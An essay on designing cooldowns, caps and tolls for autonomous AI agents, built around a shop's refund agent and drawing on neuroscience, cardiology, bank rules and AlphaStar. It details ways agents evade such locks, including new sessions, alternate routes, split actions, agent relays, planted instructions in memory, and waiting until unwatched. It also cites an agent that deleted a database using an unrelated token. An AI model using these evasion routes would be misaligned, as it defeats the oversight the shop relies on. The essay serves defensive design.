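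With a limit of 20 refunds between reviews, the shop would need four reviews in an eight-hour day with 80 refunds. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take one hour, compared with almost seven hours for reviewing every refund separately. Seeing 20 refunds side by side also makes a pattern easier to spot. But the agent can send up to 20 wrong refunds before anyone looks, so the shop may still want a cooldown to spread them out. The count must return to zero only after a review, because if it also resets overnight or when a session ends, an adversary can wait for the reset.

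Osogami acknowledges that such limits would slow the spread of autonomous agents, and intends that effect. A company that bought an agent to work through the night may see this as the main drawback.

### Who is waiting

Whether a timer is enough depends on why the agent would act again. A malfunctioning agent isn't planning to wait out the timer. If a bank's system fails for five minutes and the agent keeps retrying a payment, a ten-minute cooldown outlasts the failure and solves the problem by itself. An agent that has misread a shop's returns policy will still issue wrong refunds after any cooldown, but it does nothing to hide them. Complaints and odd totals accumulate, so λ is usually above zero, and the shop can set the lock's length by its stopping time.

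An outside attacker may steer the agent by planting instructions in a message or web page that it reads. A cooldown stops the attacker only if something the attack depends on expires first. A flash loan cannot outlast even a short delay, but the Bonk attacker bought tokens and could hold them for days. A stolen password works until its owner changes it. A planted instruction may disappear from the agent's history. On most of their tasks, Jin and colleagues ran agents that discarded their oldest history once it passed a set length, though they always kept the user's original instruction. But if the agent has copied the planted instruction into a lasting memory or a scheduled job, it will still be there when the cooldown ends.

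The shop can make waiting harder for this attacker by clearing the agent's memory and cancelling its scheduled jobs after each high-impact action, but an honest agent would also lose its unfinished work. The gateway must keep its own record of past actions through the reset, or the cooldown would end early.

A timer helps least against an agent with a persistent aim of its own, which is also the most speculative case. Osogami notes that such an agent might behave harmlessly until a chosen date, or act only when its supervisors are not paying attention. Clearing its memory would remove a plan in progress, but if the aim came from training, every new session would start with that aim. The agent could also spread its actions out so that each looked normal, which would bring λ close to zero. A limit on unreviewed actions would still force a review eventually, since waiting does not reset the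 count, but the reviewer would then have to recognise a plan disguised as ordinary work.

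## Can an agent act around the lock?

An adversary that acts around the lock may avoid even the delay of waiting it out, because a lock affects only what its designer attached it to. If the shop's cooldown applies to one conversation, the agent can send the next refund in another. If it covers only the refund tool, the agent can pay the customer with a gift card.

An agent can find such a gap without being hostile. A refused request is an obstacle to its task, and people use agents largely because they get past obstacles. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database was trying to fix a credentials problem when it used a token from an unrelated file. A designer therefore has to look for gaps in the lock's scope even if nobody is attacking.

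### A new session

AWS warns that a rate limit built from AgentCore's temporal rules applies only within one session. The caller supplies the session identifier, and a new identifier starts a new count. A gateway with temporal rules rejects requests that omit the identifier.

What the cooldown prevents depends on what the shop treats as one session. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* compares several choices, which would affect the shop's ten-minute rule as follows:

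| Sessions | What the cooldown blocks | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| One per request | Nothing, since the history is always empty | Every refund |
| One per conversation | A second refund in the same conversation | A second refund to the same customer in a new conversation |
| One per customer | A second refund to the same customer | The same mistake with the next customer |
| One for the whole shop | Any second refund | Payments that don't pass through the gateway |

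AWS recommends starting with one session per conversation and advises against a single session for all users, because limits on individual users then lose their meaning. This is poor advice for a cooldown meant to contain a repeated error, because the next customer's conversation starts with an empty history. A session shared by all users can also support rules for individual customers, because a temporal condition can require that the earlier refund went to the same customer as the current one.

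The agent usually can't change the session. The shop's website sends the session identifier with the first request, and AWS puts it into a signed token that accompanies later calls and that no program along the way can alter. But an agent that has its own credentials and calls the gateway directly chooses the identifier itself. An agent can also get around the lock if it can start a new conversation, for example by answering a customer in a new email thread. To prevent this, the shop's own software should derive the identifier from something the agent can't change, such as the shop's bank account number.

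AgentCore also keeps separate histories for two agents that log in under different names, even if they send the same identifier. They can share a cooldown only if they log in under the same name, but then the login no longer shows which agent sent which refund.

### Another route to the same resource

A lock on `issue_refund` covers only one way of giving a customer money. The agent may also be able to issue store credit, lower the price of an order after the sale, or email a clerk to ask for a payment. Railway had a similar gap, since its dashboard delayed deletions but its API did not.

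The shop can lock every route it knows about, but it may miss some. Attaching the lock to the resource itself is more reliable. The bank then refuses any second payment from the account during the cooldown, even if the agent starts a new session, switches tools or uses a stolen token. The designer still has to identify the resources worth protecting, but that is easier than finding every route to them.

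A lock on the resource itself works only if whoever runs the resource offers one. The shop can change its own gateway, but it can't make its bank add a cooldown. A lock on the bank account also doesn't cover store credit, which costs the shop money without any payment leaving the account.

### Several small actions

Suppose only refunds above $500 start a cooldown. An agent can then pay out $2,000 in five refunds of $400 without starting one. It may not be trying to avoid the cooldown, since an order of five items can lead to five separate refunds.

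US banks must report cash deposits or withdrawals that total more than $10,000 for one person in one business day. Some customers have long tried to avoid a report by making several smaller deposits, so the regulations add them together. eCFR's *Aggregation*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, counts all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), several transactions count as one if the bank knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau responsible for these reports, gives the example of a person who deposits $5,000 in cash into one account and $6,000 into another later that day. A bank that knows about both deposits must treat them as a total of $11,000.

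The shop can copy this directly. Its sessions and tools correspond to the branches, so a total that covers only one session or tool misses the rest. Dogwood's `sum` operator can add up the refunds to one customer, but only within a single session. With a cap of $500 in any 24 hours, the gateway allows the first $400 refund and refuses the second.

A cap limits the rate of loss but does not stop the loss. An adversary that knows the cap can take the full amount in every window, so the worst case follows the same formula as for a cooldown. With a cap of $500 a day and a stopping time of 11 days, the loss can reach $6,000. A second cap of $1,500 in any 30 days would reduce the worst case to $1,500, but the shop would have to build that cap outside Dogwood, whose longest window is 24 hours.

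The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to split transactions to evade a report. The ban covers attempts, people who help, and transactions spread over more than one bank, and the penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. A person who deposits $9,000 on each of four days stays below the daily reporting threshold but breaks the law if the purpose was to avoid a report. A gateway can't determine the purpose of the payments it adds up, so someone has to look for suspicious patterns, such as a series of refunds just below the cap.

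The bank can still accept a deposit that crosses the $10,000 line, as long as it files the report. Similarly, the shop could allow refunds that take a customer's total past $500 and send an alert. This would not affect honest customers, but it would protect the shop only if someone read the alert in time.

The right threshold can also change. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer. A shop could similarly set a higher cap for long-standing customers, although this would make their accounts more attractive to thieves.

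Adding up actions is harder when they differ in kind. To combine refunds with deleted accounts, the shop has to give each a weight, such as one point per $100 refunded and five points per account. If it sets a weight too low, the agent can do a lot of damage with that action before the total triggers the lock. Steps that each seem harmless can also cause harm in combination. An agent might copy customer records to a temporary folder and later make that folder public so a supplier can collect a different file. Each step might score only one point, but together they expose every customer's address.

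### One action that starts others

The gateway counts the action it allows but may not detect what that action leads to. At 10:00, the agent could schedule a job that sends a customer $20 every minute. The gateway would record one small action and lock the agent for ten minutes, but the job would keep running and pay out $28,800 in a day. The agent could also change the shop's website to approve returns without an inspection, and every later refund would then go out without the agent's involvement.

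The shop can send scheduled payments through the same gateway, under the same cooldown. The job's payment at 10:01 is then subject to the same lock as a payment by the agent. This works only if the job has no credentials of its own. The gateway can also assess a schedule by the total it could pay out, so that $50 a month for a year counts as $600, and refuse any schedule without an end date.

Changes to software are harder to judge in advance, because no general method can predict everything a program will do. The shop can treat every deployment as a high-impact action, but the resulting cooldown does not restrain the new software, whereas a lock on the bank account would.

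### Agents that take turns

An agent can also pass the next action to another agent whose lock is open. Nerve cells do something similar when a sound is too high for one cell to follow. A tone of 1,000 hertz has 1,000 cycles a second, but refractoriness limits a single auditory nerve fibre to 300–400 spikes a second. Andrej Kral and Jochen Tillein explain the solution, called the volley principle, in their contribution to *Limitations on Temporal Processing by Cochlear Implant Users* (Carlyon, Deeks and colleagues, 2025). Above its limit a fibre skips cycles, perhaps firing on every second or third, but different fibres skip different cycles, so together they can mark all of them.

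Each fibre still goes through its refractory period after firing, and the fibres don't have to be coordinated. If each fibre fires on a random quarter of the cycles, the chance that none of ten fibres fires on a given cycle is 0.75^10, or about 6%. With twenty fibres it is about 0.3%. The method does not work for every tone, because the spikes also have to be timed exactly. According to *Discrimination of Low-Frequency Tones Employs Temporal Fine Structure*, the timing becomes less precise between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, and above that the spikes no longer follow the cycles.

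Agents with separate locks can exceed the individual limit in the same way. If each of n agents has a cooldown of T, together they can take

n / T

actions in a given time. Forty copies of the refund agent, each with a ten-minute cooldown, can send four refunds a minute. They don't have to communicate. It is enough that all of them are busy and have the same fault.

Kral and Tillein also describe what may happen when fibres cannot take turns. A cochlear implant gives a deaf person a sense of hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve with electrical pulses. For most users, the pitch stops rising when the pulses come faster than about 300 a second. Kral and Tillein argue that the implant makes too many fibres fire at once, so all of them are refractory during the next cycle and the group can follow a tone no faster than one fibre could. They accept that confirming this would require recording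 from many fibres at the same time. Other contributors to the same article attribute at least part of the limit to stages further along the pathway to the brain.

This loss of speed is a defect in hearing, but a designer of cooldowns may want the same effect, because forty agents that share a single lock can together act no faster than one agent.

### A ring of agents

When each agent's action prompts the next agent to act, the activity can continue without a new outside request. The best-known example of such a loop is re-entry in the heart, which can cause a dangerous rhythm.

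Carmeliet (2019), in *Conduction in cardiac tissue. Historical reflections*, describes the early experiments. The biologist Alfred Mayer cut rings from the bells of jellyfish and found that a single stimulus could start a pulse that went round indefinitely. Cutting through the ring stopped the pulse at once, and shorter rings pulsed faster. The physiologist George Ralph Mines then studied rings of heart tissue. A stimulus at one point normally sends out two waves in opposite directions, which die out when they meet on the far side because each runs into tissue that the other has just made refractory. But if the tissue on one side has not yet recovered when the stimulus comes, only one wave sets off. It travels round the ring and, if the tissue at its starting point has recovered by then, goes round again.

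The wave survives if its journey takes at least as long as the refractory period. If L is the length of the path, v the speed of the wave and R the refractory period, the condition is L/v ≥ R, or

L ≥ v · R

Carmeliet gives speeds of 48 and 58 centimetres a second along the muscle fibres of calves and dogs. At 50 centimetres a second, with a refractory period of 0.2 seconds, the path must be at least 50 × 0.2 = 10 centimetres long.

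Physiologists call the product v · R the wavelength. Estimates of how short it must be to sustain re-entry in the upper chambers of the human heart vary widely. In the simulations in *Effects of Electrical and Structural Remodeling on Atrial Fibrillation Maintenance*, re-entry lasted only when the wavelength was below about 7 centimetres, and in most of them it had to be about 5. Clinical estimates are 12–13 centimetres, but they come from indirect methods that tend to overestimate it. Heart size also matters. *Guidelines for assessment of cardiac electrophysiology and arrhythmias in small animals* notes that re-entry is less common in small rodents, whose hearts have less room for a loop.

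During re-entry, each cell still rests for its full refractory period. The resting tissue behind the wave even helps sustain the wave by preventing it from turning back.

A group of agents can form the same kind of loop. Suppose six agents each manage one of a company's accounts, and correcting one account puts the next out of balance. Agent 1 moves $100, agent 2 detects the difference and moves $100, and so on, until agent 6's correction puts account 1 out of balance again. Each correction is reasonable on its own, but together the agents make transfers, and perhaps pay bank fees, without end.

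Let n be the number of agents, h the time from one agent's action to the next agent's action, and T the cooldown that each agent has individually. Agent 1 acts at time 0, agent 2 at h, agent 3 at 2h, and the task returns to agent 1 at n · h. Agent 1 can act again if its cooldown has ended by then, so the loop never stops if

n · h ≥ T

If the cooldown is 60 seconds and a hand-off takes 10 seconds, six agents are enough for the group to act every 10 seconds. Each agent still acts only once a minute, as its lock allows.

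If there are fewer agents, the outcome depends on what happens to a request that arrives too early. The heart cannot store an impulse that reaches refractory tissue, so the loop ends there. But a refused agent can try again when its lock opens.

| Agents in the ring | Task returns after | If an early request is lost | If an early request waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 seconds | Stops after 2 actions | 2 actions a minute |
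| 5 | 50 seconds | Stops after 5 actions | 5 actions a minute |
| 6 | 60 seconds | Never stops: 6 actions a minute | 6 actions a minute |
| 12 | 120 seconds | Never stops: 6 actions a minute | 6 actions a minute |

The table assumes that one task is moving around the ring. A ring of twelve agents can carry two tasks at once, half a ring apart, and then reaches the full rate of n/T, or twelve actions a minute.

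Slower hand-offs make the loop easier to sustain. With hand-offs of 30 seconds each, two agents can keep it going, although together they act only twice a minute. In the heart, re-entry likewise becomes more likely when the impulse travels more slowly or the refractory period gets shorter, according to *Determinants of myocardial conduction velocity*. Hand-offs can differ in length, because only the total time around the loop matters. If one agent reads its inbox once an hour, even a two-agent loop can outlast almost any practical cooldown shorter than an hour.

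### Breaking the ring

A longer cooldown (T) stops the loop only if T is greater than n · h (the number of agents times the time per hand-off) and refused requests are lost. With forty agents and 10-second hand-offs, T would have to be longer than 400 seconds. To choose T, the designer would need to know how many agents can join the loop and how slow they can be.

Mayer's jellyfish experiments suggest cutting the loop instead. *Non-pharmacological Treatment of Atrial Fibrillation* (Anfinsen, 2002) describes the Maze operation, in which surgeons do this to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. They cut the chamber walls in a pattern that leaves the impulse one path to follow and no area large enough for re-entry. Anfinsen put the expected mortality of this major surgery at 1–2%.

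Cutting the links between agents is much safer, but a single cut may not be enough. If any agent can message any other, the task can take another path. The company can number its agents and allow hand-offs only to higher-numbered agents, so a task reaches each agent at most once. But then an agent that checks another's work cannot send it back for correction.

A counter is less restrictive. Each task carries the number of hand-offs so far, and the gateway refuses further high-impact actions after, say, four. Internet packets carry a similar counter so that they do not circulate forever. The counter has to pass to every new task that an agent creates from an old one. This is difficult in the example of the six accounts, because the agents never message each other. Agent 2 finds that its account does not balance and cannot know that this is the second step of a loop.

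### One clock for several agents

A shared clock works even when the agents do not know about each other. If any transfer locks all six agents for 60 seconds, the group can act at most once a minute, however they pass on the task. The loop may still continue at that rate, so somebody has to find its cause.

The company first has to decide which agents share the clock. FinCEN faced a similar question when a bank knew that one man was the main owner of several businesses. It advised that common ownership alone does not require the bank to add up the businesses' cash transactions, and that the answer depends on all the facts. A company can apply a stricter rule to its own agents. An agent that creates a helper should share its clock with the helper, because otherwise it could get around a lock by creating a new helper. AWS's token can link the two when one agent calls another, because it preserves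 the original caller's identity and the session.

The cooldown also has to be tracked in one place. If a company runs two gateways with separate records, each can allow an action while the other's lock is closed, and the limit doubles to 2/T. AWS's temporal sessions do not extend across accounts or regions, and when a request passes through other software, the company has to write code to forward the token. A single central record avoids the doubling, but if it goes offline, the company must either block every high-impact action or let them all through without a cooldown.

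Cooldowns are even harder to enforce when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose a shop's agent claims compensation from a courier's agent, the courier's agent responds by charging the shop a fee, and the shop's agent disputes the fee with another claim. Each company can lock only its own agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. They distinguish between systems governed by one organisation, systems with rules agreed among several organisations, and open environments with no central authority. A common clock is straightforward in the first case and possible in the second if the companies agree on who keeps it. In an open environment, the remaining option is usually a lock on the resource,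 such as a payment network's limit on how often two accounts can charge each other.

A shared lock makes unrelated agents wait for one another. Suppose the shop pays refunds and suppliers from the same bank account, and a separate agent makes one supplier payment a day. With ten refund requests an hour and a one-hour cooldown, the account is locked about 91% of the time, so on most days refunds block the supplier payment. If the supplier agent retries only once a day, a supplier could easily go unpaid for a week.

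The shop can soften this by allowing the group more than one action per period. If each of forty agents has a ten-minute cooldown, the shop could limit the group to five refunds every ten minutes, compared with forty under separate locks. It could also reserve one payment a day for suppliers, as long as the refund agents can't use it. A separate bank account for suppliers, with its own lock, would remove the conflict, but any agent with access to both accounts could then pay out twice as often.

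## Does a faster planner gain from the lock?

Even a lock that covers every agent and every route slows only the agents' actions, not their planning. During a ten-minute cooldown, an agent can reread the order history, draft dozens of possible next actions and compare them, and a faster model can compare more. A cooldown may therefore replace many careless actions with a few well-chosen ones, which is an improvement if the agent is honest but not if an adversary controls it.

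The lock lets the agent think without holding up other important work. If the agent spends a minute comparing refunds when it isn't locked, no refund goes out in that minute, whereas during a lock it has nothing else of consequence to do. But the lock doesn't give the agent any thinking time that it couldn't have taken anyway, since an agent that is free to act is also free to wait.

A cooldown also gives people time to check the agent's actions. If the agent issues a refund every two seconds and an employee needs five minutes to check one, the employee can check one refund in 150. With a ten-minute cooldown, the employee can check every refund and have five minutes left before the next.

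### Choosing the best few

Suppose an adversary has found 100 fraudulent actions that the shop's agent could take, but the lock allows only ten before somebody stops the agent. The adversary will choose the ten most profitable, so it will lose less than the 90% of the possible gain that it would lose on average by choosing at random.

How much more depends on how unequal the candidates are. The exponential distribution is a common model when many values are small and a few are large. With a mean of 1, about 63% of candidates are worth less than the mean and 5% are worth more than 3. On average, the 100 candidates are worth 100 in total.

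We can find the value of the best ten by ranking the 100 candidates from worst to best. The worst is worth 1/100 on average, because at least one of the 100 is likely to be very small. The next is worth 1/99 more, the one after that another 1/98, and so on. After 90 steps, these amounts add up to about 2.26, the average value of the eleventh best. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the values above any given level exceed it by 1 on average. The top ten are therefore worth an average of about 3.26 each, or about 33 together. Adding all 100 amounts gives an average of about 5.2 for the single best.

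| Actions allowed, out of 100 | Value if chosen at random | Value if the best are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 84 |
| 25 | 25 | 59 |
| 10 | 10 | 33 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.2 |

Cutting actions by 90% therefore cuts their value by only 67%. The result depends on how value is distributed among the candidates. If every candidate were worth the same, total value would fall by 90%, and if values were spread evenly between 0 and 2, it would fall by 81%. If one candidate is worth more than all the others together, as the deletion at PocketOS might have been to a saboteur, limiting the number of actions hardly helps.

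The planner also has to know which candidates are best. A planner whose estimates are no better than chance achieves only the result in the middle column, and more thinking time moves its result towards the one in the right-hand column. An agent that has merely misread the returns policy handles claims as they come in, without choosing among them, so the lock reduces its harm by the full 90%.

### What the time is worth to each side

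A longer cooldown also lets the planner look at more candidates. Suppose it can find and assess ten a minute and takes the best one each time the lock opens, and that reviewers again need two hours on average to catch the plan.

| Cooldown | Candidates assessed | Value of the best | Value per hour | Chance that reviewers catch the plan during one cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 2.9 | 176 | 0.8% |
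| 10 minutes | 100 | 5.2 | 31 | 8% |
| 100 minutes | 1,000 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 57% |

Lengthening the lock from 10 minutes to 100 makes each action 44% more valuable to the adversary, but it makes reviewers seven times as likely to catch the plan before the next action. The planner's returns diminish quickly because each tenfold increase in candidates adds only about 2.3 to the value of the best. This also limits the gain from a faster planner. One that is 100 times as fast could assess 10,000 candidates in ten minutes, but the best would be worth 9.8, less than twice the original planner's best.

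Under these assumptions, a faster planner makes the lock less effective but not useless, and reviewers gain more from the interval than the planner does. Reviewers gain most when they previously had too little time, or when the harm becomes apparent without their looking for it, such as through a customer complaint.

A longer cooldown may not help reviewers if the planner spends the time on concealment. If ten times as much thought produces a plan that takes reviewers ten times as long to catch, they have no better chance of catching it than they would with a shorter cooldown. Reviewers can reduce the planner's speed advantage by using AI to check actions faster.

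### AlphaStar's action limits

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, measured how a cap on actions affects an AI player. Its program AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build economies and command armies in real time. Without a cap, a program could win by clicking faster than people can.

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by five games to none each. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the matches, gives an average of 277 actions a minute for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Rapid-fire keys inflated TLO's figure. DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's rate at 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 and 300 over 60.

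Viewers complained that the averages hid what happened at decisive moments. AlphaStar could use few actions while it built up its economy and then, in a battle, control its units faster and more precisely than any person could. The cap allowed 50 actions in five seconds, and all 50 could fall within one second. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a clarification that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. The announcement still attributes the victories to better decisions rather than faster clicking.

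Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a later version with a tighter cap of 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. They write that the limit creates "an action economy that requires prioritising actions". DeepMind says in a footnote to its October announcement that one of these actions can count as up to three on the game's own counter, so the cap is looser than it seems when compared with human figures.

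The later AlphaStar still reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three of the game's races, and ranked above 99.8% of human players. Its bursts were now slower than people's. Playing as Protoss, one of those races, it peaked at 587 effective actions a minute, compared with 1,814 for human players, although its average was slightly higher, at 187 against 165. TLO, who advised the team and co-wrote the paper, found it very different from the January version and no longer superhuman in its control. The cap may not fully explain this change, because DeepMind had also restricted AlphaStar to a camera view like a human player's.

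A separate experiment isolates the cap better. Vinyals and colleagues compared agents under different limits in a simplified set-up, with one map, one pairing of races and less training. They rated each agent over 11,000 games on an Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player:

| Limit, relative to AlphaStar's | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
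| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the allowance barely weakened the agent, which fits the selection calculation, since an agent drops its least valuable actions first. By the paper's rating formula, an agent with a quarter of the allowance would win about 38% of its games against one with the full allowance, and an agent with a tenth would win about 16%.

Looser caps produced weaker players, which the researchers did not expect. They suggest that those agents may have focused more on refining their control of individual units than on learning varied strategies. If so, a cap can make an agent better at planning, which is a problem for a shop that relies on the cap for safety, though it helps one that trusts its agent. But a limit of about four actions a second is much looser than a ten-minute lock, and StarCraft has no reviewers who use the time between actions.

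### Hurrying before a halt

A planner that expects a lock can also change what it does before the lock begins. Economists have studied this in stock markets, where a circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far. Traders who fear being unable to sell may sell early, which pushes the price towards the threshold and makes the halt more likely, a pattern known as the magnet effect. Jian, Zhu and colleagues trace the idea to a model Subrahmanyam published in 1994 (*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*).

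From 1 January 2016, China halted stock trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 13:12. Trading resumed after the halt, and the fall reached 7% by 13:33. On 7 January the two halts came at 9:42 and 9:58. The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016) reports only 14 minutes of actual trading that day. Regulators suspended the system from 8 January, after four trading days in which the market had lost more than a tenth of its value.

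According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, the Chinese regulator said the breaker had amplified the market's swings. Some observers blamed the low threshold, which would have halted trading 20 times the previous summer. The second threshold was also only two percentage points beyond the first, so traders returning from the 15-minute halt had good reason to fear being shut out for the day.

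Two bad days don't prove that the breaker caused the falls. Jian and colleagues list several earlier studies that found a magnet effect and several that found none. In their data from Chinese index futures, neither the chance of a further price fall nor ordinary volatility rose as the index approached the threshold. Sudden price jumps did become more likely, and traders' demand for immediate trades grew while the supply of offers did not. In a comparison period without breakers, the index also moved far enough to have triggered one, but being near the threshold level had no significant effect on jumps.

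*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds a stronger effect. Its model predicts that volatility rises sharply near the threshold, and the data support this. The two findings may conflict less than they seem, because Jian and colleagues removed jumps from their measure of volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that the pull towards price ceilings on single stocks increased by up to six-fold as the market-wide breaker came closer, but only in a small group of stocks. A magnet effect near a published threshold therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain. This doesn't settle whether breakers are worthwhile, since Chen and colleagues conclude that they can leave investors better or worse off overall.

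When a cooldown applies to a single agent, only that agent's own action triggers the lock, so it gains nothing by hurrying. It does have a reason to put as much as possible into each action. An agent has a reason to hurry when someone else can trigger the lock. If forty agents share a lock on the shop's bank account, an agent that expects another to act first may request its refund before it has finished checking the claim. A daily cap that is nearly used up creates the same incentive.

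Agents would do this only if they knew about the lock and planned around it. The shop can remove the incentive to ask early by handling requests in the order that customers made their claims. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering market halts by volatility instead of a price level, which weakened the pull in its model.

### Limiting size as well as frequency

The simplest way to counter a planner that saves its few actions for the largest targets is to cap the value of each target. In the example of 100 candidates, the best ten are worth 33 in total. If the gateway also refuses any action worth more than 2, ten actions can be worth at most 20 in total.

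A size limit and a cooldown each make up for a weakness in the other. If only size is limited, an agent has a reason to split a large payment into small ones, but with a cooldown each part uses up one of its few actions. A cooldown alone encourages large actions, which the size limit blocks.

The shop can easily limit the amount of money involved, the number of records a command may delete, or the number of people a message may reach. It can also limit the share of customers who first receive new software. Other harms have no obvious size. For example, a single leaked password can open a whole system. A size limit also sends every large refund to a person, even when the refund is legitimate.

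### Charging for expected harm

A more ambitious reply is to give each action a price that reflects the harm it might do, and let the agent act only while it can afford to. Hao-Hsuan Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, works out such a scheme with ideas from insurance. The price, or toll, is

toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default)

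The safe default is a milder action with the same intent, fixed in advance, such as drafting a payment for approval instead of sending it. The function ρ turns a range of possible losses into one number and gives extra weight to severe ones. Chen's main example is

ρ(L) = (1/γ) · ln E[e^(γL)]

where L is the loss, E is the average over possible outcomes and γ sets the extra weight.

Suppose a refund has a 10% chance of being wrong, a wrong refund loses the shop the full amount, and the safe default costs nothing. With γ at 0.004 per dollar, a $500 refund has an expected loss of $50 and a toll of about $124. A $5,000 refund has an expected loss of $500 and a toll of about $4,424. The toll grows about 36 times when the refund grows ten times, so saving up for one big action becomes a poor strategy.

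The agent starts with a budget. Before each action, the gateway makes a deliberately high estimate of the toll. If the budget covers the estimate, the action goes ahead and the gateway subtracts the estimate from the budget. Otherwise, the gateway blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person. As long as the estimates are high enough, the total toll of the actions taken cannot exceed the starting budget. Chen claims only this, and notes that charging tolls does not necessarily improve an agent's behaviour overall.

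The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. Somebody must be able to predict the losses from an action and from its safe default. To stop an agent from saving money by splitting actions, the gateway must update a running total of exposure before pricing each action, and that total must capture everything in the agent's history that affects the risk. The estimates must also stay high enough as the agent adapts to them, and Chen says standard statistical methods do not ensure this.

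A companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), tests the scheme by recording 360 sequences of database actions proposed by three models and replaying them under different budgets. With no gate, the average loss was about $1,075. At budgets up to 5,250 units, there was no loss. At 6,500 units, just enough to allow deleting a table, 53% of the sequences included a destructive action and the average loss was $947. A budget large enough to allow the worst action therefore gives little protection against it.

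Chen also ran the models live on two database tasks, five times each. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented the loss in all 30 runs, but it was almost bound to, because deleting the table would have used about 6,359. A simulation of five customer-service cases is more informative. A fixed limit on each action released 75% of the agent's authority (a measure that gives riskier actions more weight), with an average loss of $287. Pricing with a budget of 700 released 77%, with an average loss of $147. However, Chen set the simulated losses, and five cases are too few to show how the scheme would work in a real shop.

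Chen didn't test an agent that knows the tolls and plans around them, leaving that to future work. A fast planner is most dangerous in this case, because it can search for actions whose tolls are set too low. If one candidate action in a hundred has a toll that is far too low, an agent that handles claims as they arrive will seldom come across one. A planner that examines 100 candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a planner that examines 1,000 is almost certain to. In one of Chen's own checks, a command to delete a table carried a toll of 1,000 units when sent directly but only 230 when sent through a general-purpose database tool, so an agent with a budget of 500 was able to send it through the tool. Chen closed this gap by having the gateway read the command itself, but a planner could still exploit a single gap that nobody else has found.

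The price can also set the length of the wait. Chen's budget only shrinks, but a shop could let it refill at $500 an hour, up to a maximum of $500. Each $500 refund would then use about 15 minutes of refill, and smaller refunds would use less. A $5,000 refund would never fit within the budget, so a person would always have to approve it. A full budget would still allow four $500 refunds at once, so the shop would also need a short cooldown to space them out.

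## Where does the comparison with neurons fail, and what survives?

A neuron's spikes are all nearly the same size, so a limit on how often it fires also limits its total output, and it has no need for a size limit or a price on each action. According to *CellExcite*, which describes a program for simulating heart cells, their spikes also have the same magnitude regardless of the stimulus. An agent's refunds can vary from $5 to $5,000, so limiting how often it pays them does not limit the total amount it pays.

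### The lock is separate from the action

A neuron cannot fire without starting its refractory period, because the voltage that opens the sodium channels also shuts them. A refund and its cooldown have no such connection. The payment system works without the gateway's rule, so if someone writes the rule wrongly or deletes it, the shop may not notice until the agent sends fifty refunds in a minute.

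The shop can get closer to the neuron by making each refund use up the permission to pay. Suppose the payment software accepts a refund only with a single-use code, and a separate program issues the next code ten minutes after the agent uses the last one. If that program crashes, the agent runs out of codes and refunds stop, whereas if an ordinary cooldown rule is missing, every refund goes through. Stopping is the safer failure for payments, though customers go unpaid until somebody repairs the program. The scheme works only if the agent has no other password the payment software accepts.

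The advantage of a separate lock is that people can adjust or override it. The shop can lengthen the cooldown from ten minutes to an hour within an afternoon or exempt one kind of repair, and an employee can open the lock in an emergency.

### The agent has nothing to recover from

A neuron pauses after firing because its ion channels need time to reset. A language model needs no such rest and can request a second refund as easily as the first. The ten-minute cooldown gives customers, clerks and monitoring programs a chance to notice a mistake. Its length should therefore depend on how quickly they can do that, and switching to a better model doesn't justify shortening it if they are no faster.

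A neuron's refractory period also ends only after the membrane's voltage has fallen. If something holds the voltage up, the sodium channels stay inactivated. A ten-minute cooldown ends whether or not anything has returned to normal.

The shop could add a condition of its own, such as keeping the lock closed until ten minutes have passed and the bank's record of payments matches the shop's record of refunds owed. If a refund went out twice, the records would not match, and the lock would stay closed until an employee found out why. A program can compare the records in a second, which takes far less time than a human review. But the comparison would not catch a misread returns policy, because the agent would record each wrong refund as owed and the two records would still match.

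### A plan does not fade

A neuron soon loses any input that fails to make it fire. Macmillan's *4-3 How Neurons Integrate Information*, a textbook page, says that the voltage changes caused by other cells last only a few milliseconds before they decay. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* reports that a voltage change in cells of the human cortex takes 12–22 milliseconds to fall to about 37% of its original size (the time constant). At that rate, no more than about 1% is left after 100 milliseconds.

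The fading removes more old input than the refractory period does. By the same calculation, 85–91% of a voltage change would remain after an absolute refractory period of two milliseconds if the spike had not reset the membrane.

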